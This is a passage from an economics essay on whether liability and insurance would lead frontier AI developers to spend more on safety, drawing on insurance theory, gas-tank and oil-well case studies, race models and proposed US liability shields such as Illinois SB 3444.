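Without insurance, a developer with $10 billion spends $35 million a year on safety, so full insurance makes it safer only if more than a fifth of each change in expected claims is passed on to its premium. A developer with $50 billion already spends $115 million a year without insurance. In this model, insurance cannot make that developer more careful, and makes it less careful unless the premium reflects the full change in expected claims. Insurance is most useful for firms that could not pay the claims against them, but only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones.

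A large deductible can partly make up for poor pricing. If the developer with $10 billion had to pay the first $10 billion of any award, it would spend almost $35 million on safety even under a flat premium, since nearly all its money would still be at stake. Shavell points out that the premium slightly weakens this incentive, because the firm can't lose money it has already paid to the insurer. A $200 million premium would leave the developer with $9.8 billion and reduce its safety spending by about $1 million. The effect is larger for a firm whose premium is a large share of its assets.

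### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets

The developer with $10 billion would not buy this insurance voluntarily. Without insurance, it pays $85 million a year in safety spending and expected damages. Even with perfect pricing, full insurance would raise that to $165 million, and the extra $80 million would mostly pay for damages it could otherwise avoid through bankruptcy.

Buying only a little insurance doesn't help. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $10,000 has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm, so their expected loss is $1,000. If they bought $1,000 of insurance for $100, they would still lose their remaining $9,900 after an accident, so their expected cost would rise to $1,090.

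When firms could cause more harm than they can pay for, legislatures can make them buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell's 2005 paper compares the two requirements. An asset requirement keeps out firms with very few assets, but it doesn't make the remaining firms more careful, and it excludes some firms whose activity is worth the risk. The best asset requirement in his model is always lower than the full harm, because a firm with assets just below the harm already has almost the right incentives. Excluding that firm would prevent hardly any bad decisions and would also prevent some good ones.

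Compulsory insurance works better when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Shavell considers someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves them $100. If they have to buy $500,000 of insurance, the same improvement saves them $500 in premiums. In the running example, the developer with $10 billion would have to find another $40 billion to meet a $50 billion asset requirement. Risk-priced insurance produces the same $115 million of safety spending for a premium of $50 million a year.

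When insurers can't observe care, an asset requirement may be better than compulsory insurance. Suppose an accident would cost 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 lowers its probability from 15% to 10%. Someone with 50 to lose saves an expected 2.50 by taking the precaution, so it is just worthwhile. If the law makes them pay a premium of 1, they have only 49 left to lose, the expected saving falls to 2.45, and they stop taking the precaution. Shavell chose these numbers to illustrate the point, and such a small premium would rarely have this effect. Insurance can still be better when insurers can't observe care if care makes little difference to the risk, because the premium discourages activities whose benefits don't justify their risk.

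Shavell's main model deals with individuals, some of whom can't afford a premium even though their activity is worthwhile. A company may be able to borrow against its future profits to pay the premium. He therefore thinks full compulsory insurance is desirable for companies that endanger strangers, if insurers can observe how much care a company takes. The case for compulsory insurance is weaker when the victims are a company's own customers, since customers who understand the danger will pay less for a risky product.

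The result also depends on whether precautions reduce the probability of harm or its size. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed Shavell's model so that care reduces the size instead of the probability. They found that it could be best to allow only people who can pay for the harm to take part in the activity. Trout reads the two papers together as favoring asset requirements when care mainly affects probability, and insurance when it mainly affects size.

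Insurance can reward a developer for precautions that limit the harm. An uninsured developer with $10 billion would save little or nothing by taking them. Suppose a faster way to shut down a model would halve the developer's possible liability from $50 billion to $25 billion. With risk-priced insurance, its yearly bill for safety and premiums would fall from $165 million to about $130 million.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

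American gas stations provide an unusually good test of risk pricing. Federal regulations issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, either by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or by joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner the same small fee, whatever the condition of the tanks. Such fees were typically about $100 per tank a year, and gasoline taxes paid for most of the funds' remaining costs.

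By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its own, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

Private insurers charged very different prices for different tanks. One large insurer's basic rates in 2004 ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who chose a double-walled tank over a single-walled one would save about $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value, while the double-walled tank cost only about $3,000 more. Another insurer refused to cover old steel tanks without rust protection.

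| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

The number of leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were phasing out the worst tanks, but Michigan's yearly rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues estimate that this extra reduction prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million in cleanup costs.

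That estimate may be somewhat too high. Michigan started with older tanks and a higher leak rate, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50, and the switch to private insurance would account for about 2,000 fewer leaks, which is still a large effect.

The share of sites still operating fell by almost the same amount in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, so Michigan did not get safer simply by losing more gas stations. Its owners seem to have replaced or closed their worst tanks sooner. When a federal exemption for old tanks ended in 1998, the number of active sites dropped abruptly in the other two states but not in Michigan.

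Some Michigan owners might instead have hidden their leaks, since reporting one raised the premium by 10–20% at one insurer. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because owners faced a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, and buyers usually test the soil before purchasing a gas station. Insurers have no comparable test for incidents that an AI developer has hidden.

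The study compares good pricing with almost no pricing (the top and bottom rows of the insurance table above), not insurance with no insurance. Still, it shows that business owners will pay for precautions to lower a premium, even when they save only a few hundred dollars a year. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can also reach small firms that ignore safety rules and would escape fines through bankruptcy.

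### Oil and gas wells in Texas

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas companies to obtain private cover for environmental damage that they might be unable to pay for. The price of this cover depended on each company's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

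The requirement took effect for each company when it renewed its yearly license, starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply. Boomhower found that the rule raised the share of companies leaving the industry each year from roughly 11% to 16%. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left in the first year of the rule, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7%.

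Departing companies also abandoned fewer wells with nobody left to seal them, down from about eight for every 100 leases they operated before the rule to between two and three afterward. The rate at which companies broke state rules fell by about 23%. Violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, as one would expect if small companies had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid liability.

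Much of this improvement came about because many companies with the worst records left the market, and most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Small companies that stayed also produced about 5% less once the rule applied to them. In the accident model, this is a benefit if those wells were not worth their risk, but it isn't the same as each company spending more on safety.

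The Texas companies generally obtained bonds rather than ordinary insurance. AssuredPartners' *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators* explains that a bond guarantees payment but leaves the operator financially responsible. A bonded company therefore has less reason to be careless than an insured one. The Texas results are good evidence that making firms pay for the damage they cause works, but weak evidence that insurers can control moral hazard.

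### Insurers as regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that they often do. It compares an insurer to a regulator, because an insurer has to judge which precautions are worthwhile and check whether its customers take them. American car insurers were rating how well cars protected people in a crash long before the federal safety agency did, and they lobbied the government to require airbags. Property insurers have pressed towns to adopt stricter building codes.

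Insurers have a reason to reduce danger even though it creates demand for their product, because once they have sold a policy, every accident they prevent saves them money. They can also charge safer customers lower premiums, which helps them win business from competitors.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more skeptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They point out that if one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor that didn't pay can offer that customer a lower premium. So insurers in a competitive market have less reason to invest in safety. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be quite effective.

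Trout collects evidence that fits both views. A 2004 study of car insurance found strong signs of moral hazard. In more recent research, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. These findings are compatible because a crash can raise a driver's premiums under any policy, but only monitoring rewards careful driving between crashes. In studies of pollution, insurance seems to do little to reduce small, frequent releases and sometimes makes them worse, but it tends to reduce catastrophic ones.

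Liability insurers can also cut costs without improving safety, because they pay for successful legal claims and not directly for harm. Trout cites research showing that insurers who cover employers against discrimination lawsuits mostly coach them on how to avoid being sued. According to Trout, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, finds that cyber insurers reduce their customers' liability by hiring lawyers who hide damning information, even though this makes further harm more likely.

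The running example shows why a developer might be tempted to spend on lawyers instead of safety. When the developer spends $115 million on safety, another $1 million would lower its $50 million premium by only $1 million. If it could instead spend $1 million on lawyers who made a successful claim against it 10% less likely, its premium would fall by $5 million. It would then also cut its safety spending by about $5 million, because it would have less liability to avoid.

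Trout concludes that clear, strict liability suits insurance best, since it leaves fewer ways to win through legal tactics. This seems right, although even under strict liability a developer could dispute whether its model caused the harm. The evidence from cyber insurance is the most worrying for AI, because both fields involve software, fast-changing threats and failures that outsiders may never hear about.

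### When insurance is likely to reduce harm

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, set out to identify when insurance reduces harm overall. His employer did not fund the research but could benefit if governments required AI companies to buy insurance.

He first considers how badly firms would behave without insurance, because if they already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make their decisions worse. He sees the most room for improvement with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than a firm's customers, since customers punish companies for dangerous products but may not notice a small risk to everyone else. Overconfidence also matters more for rare disasters, because a founder who underestimates them may never discover the mistake. A yearly premium for that risk makes it much harder to ignore.

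Insurers then need to be willing and able to do the work. They give more attention to a few large customers than to many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention. He also favors specialized insurers, such as the pool that employs its own engineers to inspect American nuclear plants, and mutuals, which their customers own. A mutual's customers benefit directly when other members are careful, and they can put pressure on a careless member.

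A single insurer for the whole industry would avoid the problem that Abraham and Schwarcz describe, because no competitor could take its customers after it had made them safer. But Trout warns that under a negligence rule, such an insurer might keep claims down by discouraging all AI developers from adopting better precautions. Courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do, so any improvement by one developer would raise the standard for the rest.

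Some risks are also harder to price than others. Insurers need fairly stable law to predict what courts will award, and they struggle with harms that appear decades later, as asbestos diseases did. Criminals make prediction harder because they change their tactics in response to new defenses. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers do reasonably well at pricing dangers they have thought about, such as nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths, even if the probabilities are uncertain. They did not foresee terrorism on the scale of the September 11 attacks or the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic, and afterward the supply of insurance shrank or its price jumped.

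Frontier AI meets about half of these conditions. The industry has a few large companies with the staff to answer an insurer's questions, and the possible losses are big enough to justify a serious inspection. But the technology changes quickly, courts have decided very little, and nobody has records of past catastrophes. An insurer could check whether a developer tested a model, who can use it and how fast the company can shut it down, but it would find it much harder to estimate how much each safeguard reduces the chance of a disaster. The Michigan insurers, by contrast, knew what makes tanks leak, so they could charge ten times as much for an old tank.

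If AI insurers could not tell which precautions work, they might still offer lower premiums for some of them. Developers would then spend money on whatever earned a discount, even though it might not make their systems safer.

### Insurance for frontier developers

By the end of 2025, AI developers had some insurance for ordinary harms and very little for catastrophes. Trout describes three kinds of policy that technology companies commonly hold. Errors-and-omissions insurance might pay if a negligently built AI agent gave false information or put a bug in a customer's code. General liability insurance might pay if a product containing the agent injured someone or damaged property. A few cyber policies might pay if the agent created a security weakness or made a data breach worse.

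Very few of these policies mentioned AI. Insurers call this "silent AI" because the wording does not clearly include or exclude AI harms. Courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favor, and brokers expected existing insurance to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, though insurers could still dispute individual claims.

Insurers had begun to specify whether their policies covered AI. More of them were adding AI exclusions, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A few insurers had started to offer explicit AI cover. If exclusions become normal, developers and their business customers will have to buy AI cover separately or carry the risk themselves. Separate policies could improve incentives, since insurers selling them have to consider what makes one AI company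 riskier than another.

Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from catastrophes involving warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, or the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a company with a $5 million limit per claim faced 50 lawsuits over a single data breach, the insurer would pay at most $5 million in total.

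The running example uses $50 billion of cover, but Trout thinks one company could buy only about $20 billion, and would need several policies to get it. Even $20 billion could make a large difference if insurers priced it well. Suppose the developer with $10 billion bought $20 billion of risk-priced insurance that paid only after its own money ran out, an arrangement that Trout says Weil prefers. With about $30 billion at stake, the developer would spend around $90 million a year on safety instead of $35 million, and the yearly risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.17%. Victims of a $100 billion catastrophe would still go without most of their compensation.

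Price is another obstacle. Typical cyber insurance costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy limit each year, and the developer's $50 billion of risk-priced cover falls within that range at 0.1%. But Trout expects that any insurers willing to cover AI catastrophes would charge more than 10% of the limit. At 10%, the developer's premium would be $5 billion a year instead of $50 million, and it would probably close or move. If it could afford to stay, the high price alone wouldn't make it any safer, because an insurer that knows too little about AI might charge every developer the same flat 10%.

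Insurers in most new markets know little about the risks, so they sell small policies, wait for claims and adjust their prices. They can learn about chatbot errors this way, but they can't wait for several AI catastrophes to set prices for those. Private insurers would not offer affordable cover for the worst losses after September 11, or in the early years of nuclear power, until governments stepped in. Trout thinks the same would happen with AI, so he wants the law to require catastrophe cover.

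The richest developers might respond to such a requirement by insuring themselves. Many large corporations own a captive, an insurance company that covers only its parent. Trout expects Google and Microsoft would use theirs if the law allowed it. A captive's premiums and payments stay within the corporate group, so the group loses as much in a disaster as it would without insurance.

In the basic accident model, a captive insurer doesn't change safety spending, provided that the parent can pay. A developer with $50 billion at stake spends $115 million on safety with or without a captive. But a captive provides no outside opinion about the risk. If the parent's executives wrongly believe that the yearly risk is close to zero, they can set the captive's premium close to zero too.

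## Competition, customers and expected rescue

A developer would have commercial reasons to spend on safety even without pressure from courts or insurers, because customers avoid products that harm them. It also has commercial reasons to hurry, and it may expect the government to help if something goes badly wrong. These incentives and expectations affect how much liability changes its spending on safety.

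### What customers already pay for

Suppose that the catastrophe in the running example would hurt only the developer's own customers, that they understand the risk, and that the developer would owe them no compensation. With no safety spending, the customers expect to lose $1 billion a year, so together they will pay $1 billion a year less for the product. Each dollar cut from their expected loss raises what they will pay by a dollar. The developer therefore spends $150 million a year on safety, as it would under full liability. Even a developer with only $10 billion would spend this much, because the risk lowers its revenue every year, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

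If customers noticed only a tenth of the risk, the developer would spend $35 million on safety without liability and $150 million with full liability, provided it could pay the damages. If the victims were all strangers, a developer that faced no liability would spend nothing.

According to the economic literature Trout cites, companies may spend too much on safety to win each other's customers when their products are close substitutes, but they tend to spend too little when customers can't tell how safe a product is. Chatbot users can look up how often a model hallucinates (presents false claims as fact), and a developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage. Users are less likely to know how a company uses their data, and business customers struggle to assess complex systems that keep changing.

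Sometimes the customer wants the harmful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of intimate images made without the consent of the person shown. The harm falls on that person, and market pressure from the user offers them no protection.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many people use frontier AI through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation. In the basic model, the provider bears none of this loss and invests in safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer language model.

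The provider chooses its safety investment and then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency decides how much safety training to add and then how much to sell. The provider's investment makes the model safer for every agency, while an agency's training benefits only that agency.

Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower an agency's costs and let it take business from the others, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when business moves between agencies. The provider may invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates. If it gets half of that value through a subscription fee, and has to quadruple its investment to double the benefit, Tsoy's formulas imply that it invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies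 still do some safety work of their own. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but each bargains separately.

Shifting liability from agencies to the provider may only raise the provider's fees. If an agency's accidents cost $100,000 a year and the law moves $40,000 of that to the provider, the provider charges the agency $40,000 more, and safety investment and profits stay the same. New liability, on top of what the agencies already bear, makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety work, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages safety work. Investment rises if safety work can prevent most of the new costs and may fall if it can't.

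Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more safety training. It also leaves out bankruptcy, which matters for liability. If an agency couldn't pay for the harm its chatbot did to strangers, making a richer provider liable would compensate victims for losses they would otherwise have borne, even if the provider charged a higher fee.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

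Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study minimum safety standards in a market with a provider and a specialist that adapts the provider's model for a particular use, such as medicine. The provider works on safety first, and the specialist then adds to it. The table below applies their formulas to a simple case in which each company's revenue equals the product's final safety level and its costs equal the square of its own contribution to that level.

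| Minimum standard | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for the provider's model, 1.2 for the specialist's product | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A minimum of 0.8 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The provider knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 whatever happens, so it stops contributing. When suitable standards bind both companies, the product becomes safer and both earn more than they would without rules, because each benefits from the other's extra effort.

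Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, the agencies make up for any shortfall in the provider's work until safety reaches the level they prefer, so a required minimum never reduces investment and has no effect if it is below that level. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount however little the provider does, so it doesn't replace the provider's lost effort. Both papers are theoretical, and real companies could behave either way. The risk of backfiring is greater for rules aimed only at organizations that use AI, such as hospitals, than for the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which regulate the model's developer.

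### The race for the lead

In March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at roughly 75 times its most recent annual revenue. Trout reports that the company had spent over $5 billion on research and development the previous year, about 150% of its revenue. Spending like this makes sense only if the company expects to win a large share of a very large market. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

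Keeping a lead can be worth more to a developer than the expected liability it would avoid by testing longer. Suppose another month of testing would cut the hypothetical developer's risk of a catastrophe that year from 0.5% to 0.25%. The developer would save $25 million in expected liability if it had $10 billion to lose, and $250 million if it had $100 billion to lose. But if the delay made it one percentage point less likely to win a market worth $30 billion, its expected loss would be $300 million, so it would skip the tests even under full liability.

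The delay might cost society very little, because a rival would gain most of what the developer lost. Full liability leads to the right level of care in the basic accident model, where the firm's spending on safety is also society's cost. In a race, part of the firm's cost is a transfer to a competitor, so making the firm pay for all the harm may not lead it to take enough care.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* considers a disaster that would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it. If a company would suffer the same loss whether it raced or waited, the loss gives it no reason to wait. Private liability, however, falls on the company responsible, so a developer can reduce it by holding back.

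Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that shared danger can lead firms to slow down. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to improve their AI. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading system gets further ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, the leader eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can occur. Shared danger restrains these firms because the leader can reduce it by pausing, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* a company that waits remains just as exposed.

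Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also bore some of society's losses. Liability could therefore lead two firms to show restraint instead of racing. But it would add little if the disaster had already destroyed most of the assets they could pay with. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

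*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three developers. When racing, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at racing speed, which the common rule would reduce to about 4%. Requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from an assumed 5%, would reduce it only to about 54%. A larger safety budget may therefore be a poor substitute for more time, although these probabilities are not forecasts.

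Gan also separates two causes of the extra risk: each developer wants to win, and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The desire to win explains about 65% of the extra risk in the main scenario, and 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Liability targets the second cause. If one developer slowed down alone, its rivals would slow only part of the way, so it would achieve much less than a common rule would.

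In September 2026, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In the model, it could make development safer but would not slow the race.

More competitors also mean more chances for one of them to make an honest mistake. If each of five developers independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be 41%. Trout mentions this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, as a reason for developers to share information.

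### Safety research that rivals can copy

Some safety work, such as securing company computers, mainly protects the developer that pays for it, but research can also help its rivals. Friedman points out that many companies can use the same safety tool at once, and that rivals can easily copy or reverse-engineer it after its release, so its inventor struggles to profit from it.

Suppose a new technique would halve the risk at any level of safety spending. The hypothetical developer could then spend about $35 million a year less on other precautions and keep its risk the same. Five identical developers using the technique would save a total of about $175 million a year. But if the research cost $100 million a year, no single developer would pay for it.

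Raising liability doesn't solve this problem on the running example's curve. The technique saves a developer the same $35 million whether the developer stands to lose $10 billion or $100 billion, because the saving comes from other safety spending that the developer no longer needs. Other curves would give different results, but a developer would still ignore the benefit to its rivals. Public grants or a jointly funded laboratory would address the problem more directly.

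Trout expects developers to neglect exploratory safety research in particular, because most of its cost comes before anyone knows whether it will work. Refining an established training method is easier to justify, since it often improves the product too.

### Expecting a rescue

A developer may also expect the government to limit its losses after a disaster, and take less care as a result. Trout calls this "charity hazard". He thinks it requires a catastrophe big enough to trigger an emergency response and an industry that the government considers too important to lose. AI increasingly seems to meet the second condition, since Democratic and Republican administrations have both treated it as vital to the US economy and national security.

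In the running example, suppose the developer could pay the full $100 billion but sees an even chance that the government would cover everything above $10 billion. It then expects to pay $55 billion after a catastrophe, and its safety spending falls from $150 million a year to about $120 million. If it were certain of the rescue, it would spend only $35 million a year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so at least one real company can pay a very large bill and could therefore be tempted to count on help with it.

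A developer with only $10 billion already ignores any liability beyond that amount, so government payments to victims wouldn't change its incentives. But if its owners expected a rescue that let them keep half of the $10 billion after a catastrophe, they would have only $5 billion to lose and would spend nothing on safety.

The government might also help a company in less obvious ways than a bailout, such as containing the damage at public expense or giving the company cheap loans and new contracts to help it recover. Trout found little sign of such help after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds at first.

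Public anger could also make a rescue impossible, and developers might instead fear a shutdown of the whole industry, as nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. The US government has refused to give developers a liability shield, but a refusal before any disaster is weak evidence of what it would do if a company that its armed forces or hospitals depended on were about to fail.

Governments can charge for the protection they provide, but they often do it badly. The federal terrorism insurance program charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that the program has made insurers less careful than those in similar programs abroad, where prices presumably give them more reason to limit their risk.

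### What is known about safety spending

The evidence on actual safety budgets is much weaker than the theory. Gan's figure of 5% of computing power is an assumption. The $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development covers computing, salaries and data, and Trout gives no separate figure for safety.

Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little there about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks the company is also playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety, to look like a normal business. A company's publicity may overstate its commitment to safety, but if he is right, what it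 tells investors may understate it.

Independent assessments give only indirect evidence that AI developers underinvest in safety, because none of them measures budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these work over time. Trout cites press reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or finishing them after release, and notes that OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to study the control of superhuman AI. In a survey published in 2024, 70% of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority.

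Even a published budget would be hard to interpret. Work that stops a model from making things up is both a safety measure and an improvement to the product, so two companies could do the same work and report very different safety spending.

None of this evidence can show how liability affects what developers spend on safety. To measure that effect, economists would need comparable safety budgets and a natural experiment like the ones in medicine. There are only a few frontier developers, and most face the same American laws, so comparing them might still be difficult even if every company published its full accounts.

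## Proposals to limit or widen liability for frontier AI

Some American bills would excuse a developer from liability for an AI catastrophe if it met certain conditions, while others would make it pay no matter how careful it had been. None of the American bills described here appears to have become law by early December 2026, and those before Congress will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass them first.

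### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from claims over the largest disasters. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill covered events that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, including attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. A developer would not be liable for such an event if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the official summary in BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

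OpenAI supported the bill, saying this approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children.

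Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk one knows about. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that this was a very low bar, because a company's state of mind doesn't normally matter in law when its activity is highly dangerous. In the accident model, the bill works like a negligence rule with a weak standard of care. Suppose courts would call the developer in the running example reckless only if it spent less than $20 million a year on safety. It would then spend exactly $20 million, whether it had $10 billion or $100 billion to lose, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe would be 0.67%. If it were fully liable and had enough money to pay, it would spend $150 million and the risk would be 0.05%.

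The $1 billion threshold could also discourage a negligent developer from containing a disaster. If its model caused $900 million of property damage, the victims could sue for all of it. If the damage reached $1.1 billion, they could recover nothing unless the developer had been reckless. A developer that was negligent but not reckless, and that contained a $2 billion disaster at $900 million, would therefore owe $900 million more than if it had done nothing. Concern for its reputation would probably still lead it to try to limit the damage.

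The bill went back to the Illinois Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, and Illinois enacted its audit law, SB 315, instead. OpenAI has since taken a different position on regulation. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in October it told reporters it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Neither request addressed who should pay after a catastrophe.

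### Shields for professional use and certified developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025 to cover a much narrower set of harms. If a doctor, lawyer or other "learned professional" made an error while using an AI product, the client could sue the professional but not the developer. The bill would override state-law claims over these errors, except for claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use of the product, according to its text on congress.wiki. Developers would have to disclose how their systems work to qualify for this protection, and reckless developers would not get it. Lummis wanted to settle who is liable when professionals use AI in sensitive medical, legal or financial situations, according to an adapted news story on the site NBC News Clone.

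This shield would probably change safety spending less than one might expect. A clinic that expects a diagnostic tool to add $100,000 a year to its malpractice costs will pay about $100,000 a year less for it, so the developer still gains by making the tool safer. This incentive depends on the clinic being able to judge how safe the tool is, which is a good reason to make disclosure a condition of the shield. The shield would matter more where professionals underestimate the risk or can't pay for their mistakes. It has little bearing on catastrophes that are not caused by professionals such as doctors or lawyers.

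Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a broader exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get a safe harbor (protection from liability on stated conditions) against lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. They could still be sued over other harm.

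Because certification is voluntary, a certifier can't demand more than the developer expects to save. The table applies this to the running example, assuming that the catastrophe would come from misuse and that certification removes all liability for it.

| What the developer can pay ($ billion) | Chance that courts dismiss the claim | Safety spending without certification ($ million a year) | Most it would spend to be certified ($ million a year) |
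|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 150 | 200 |
| 100 | 80% | 69 | 119 |
| 10 | None | 35 | 85 |
| 10 | 80% | 0 | 20 |

In every row, a demanding certifier could make the developer spend more on safety than liability does, because the developer would spend more on precautions if that exempted it from damages. With $10 billion and certain liability, for instance, it would accept an $85 million safety program, which would cut the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.18%. This is the best argument for a safe harbor, and it is strongest where lawsuits work badly.

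But the developer would choose the cheapest certifier. If a certifier offered the same protection for a $20 million program, every developer in the table would take it, although three of the four would be at least as safe without certification. Ball's plan therefore depends on the government noticing a lax certifier and withdrawing its authority before a disaster, which requires much of the expertise that private certification was meant to supply. Victims would also lose their claim against the developer, even if the certifier had done its job well.

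Ball later wrote a different draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which aims to "clarify and reinforce the common law" to hold AI developers accountable. It also includes a three-year national "learning period" meant to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. People who oppose detailed regulation can still accept lawsuits, and their opposition can even be a reason to rely on them.

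### How good is the case for limiting liability?

Supporters of limits argue that developers need clear rules. The argument is reasonable where a developer would spend less on safety because it doubts courts will ever hold it responsible, or where the uncertainty costs it money without making anyone safer. But a clear rule doesn't have to be lenient. A court that announced a $150 million standard of care would give the developer in the running example as much certainty as a complete shield would.

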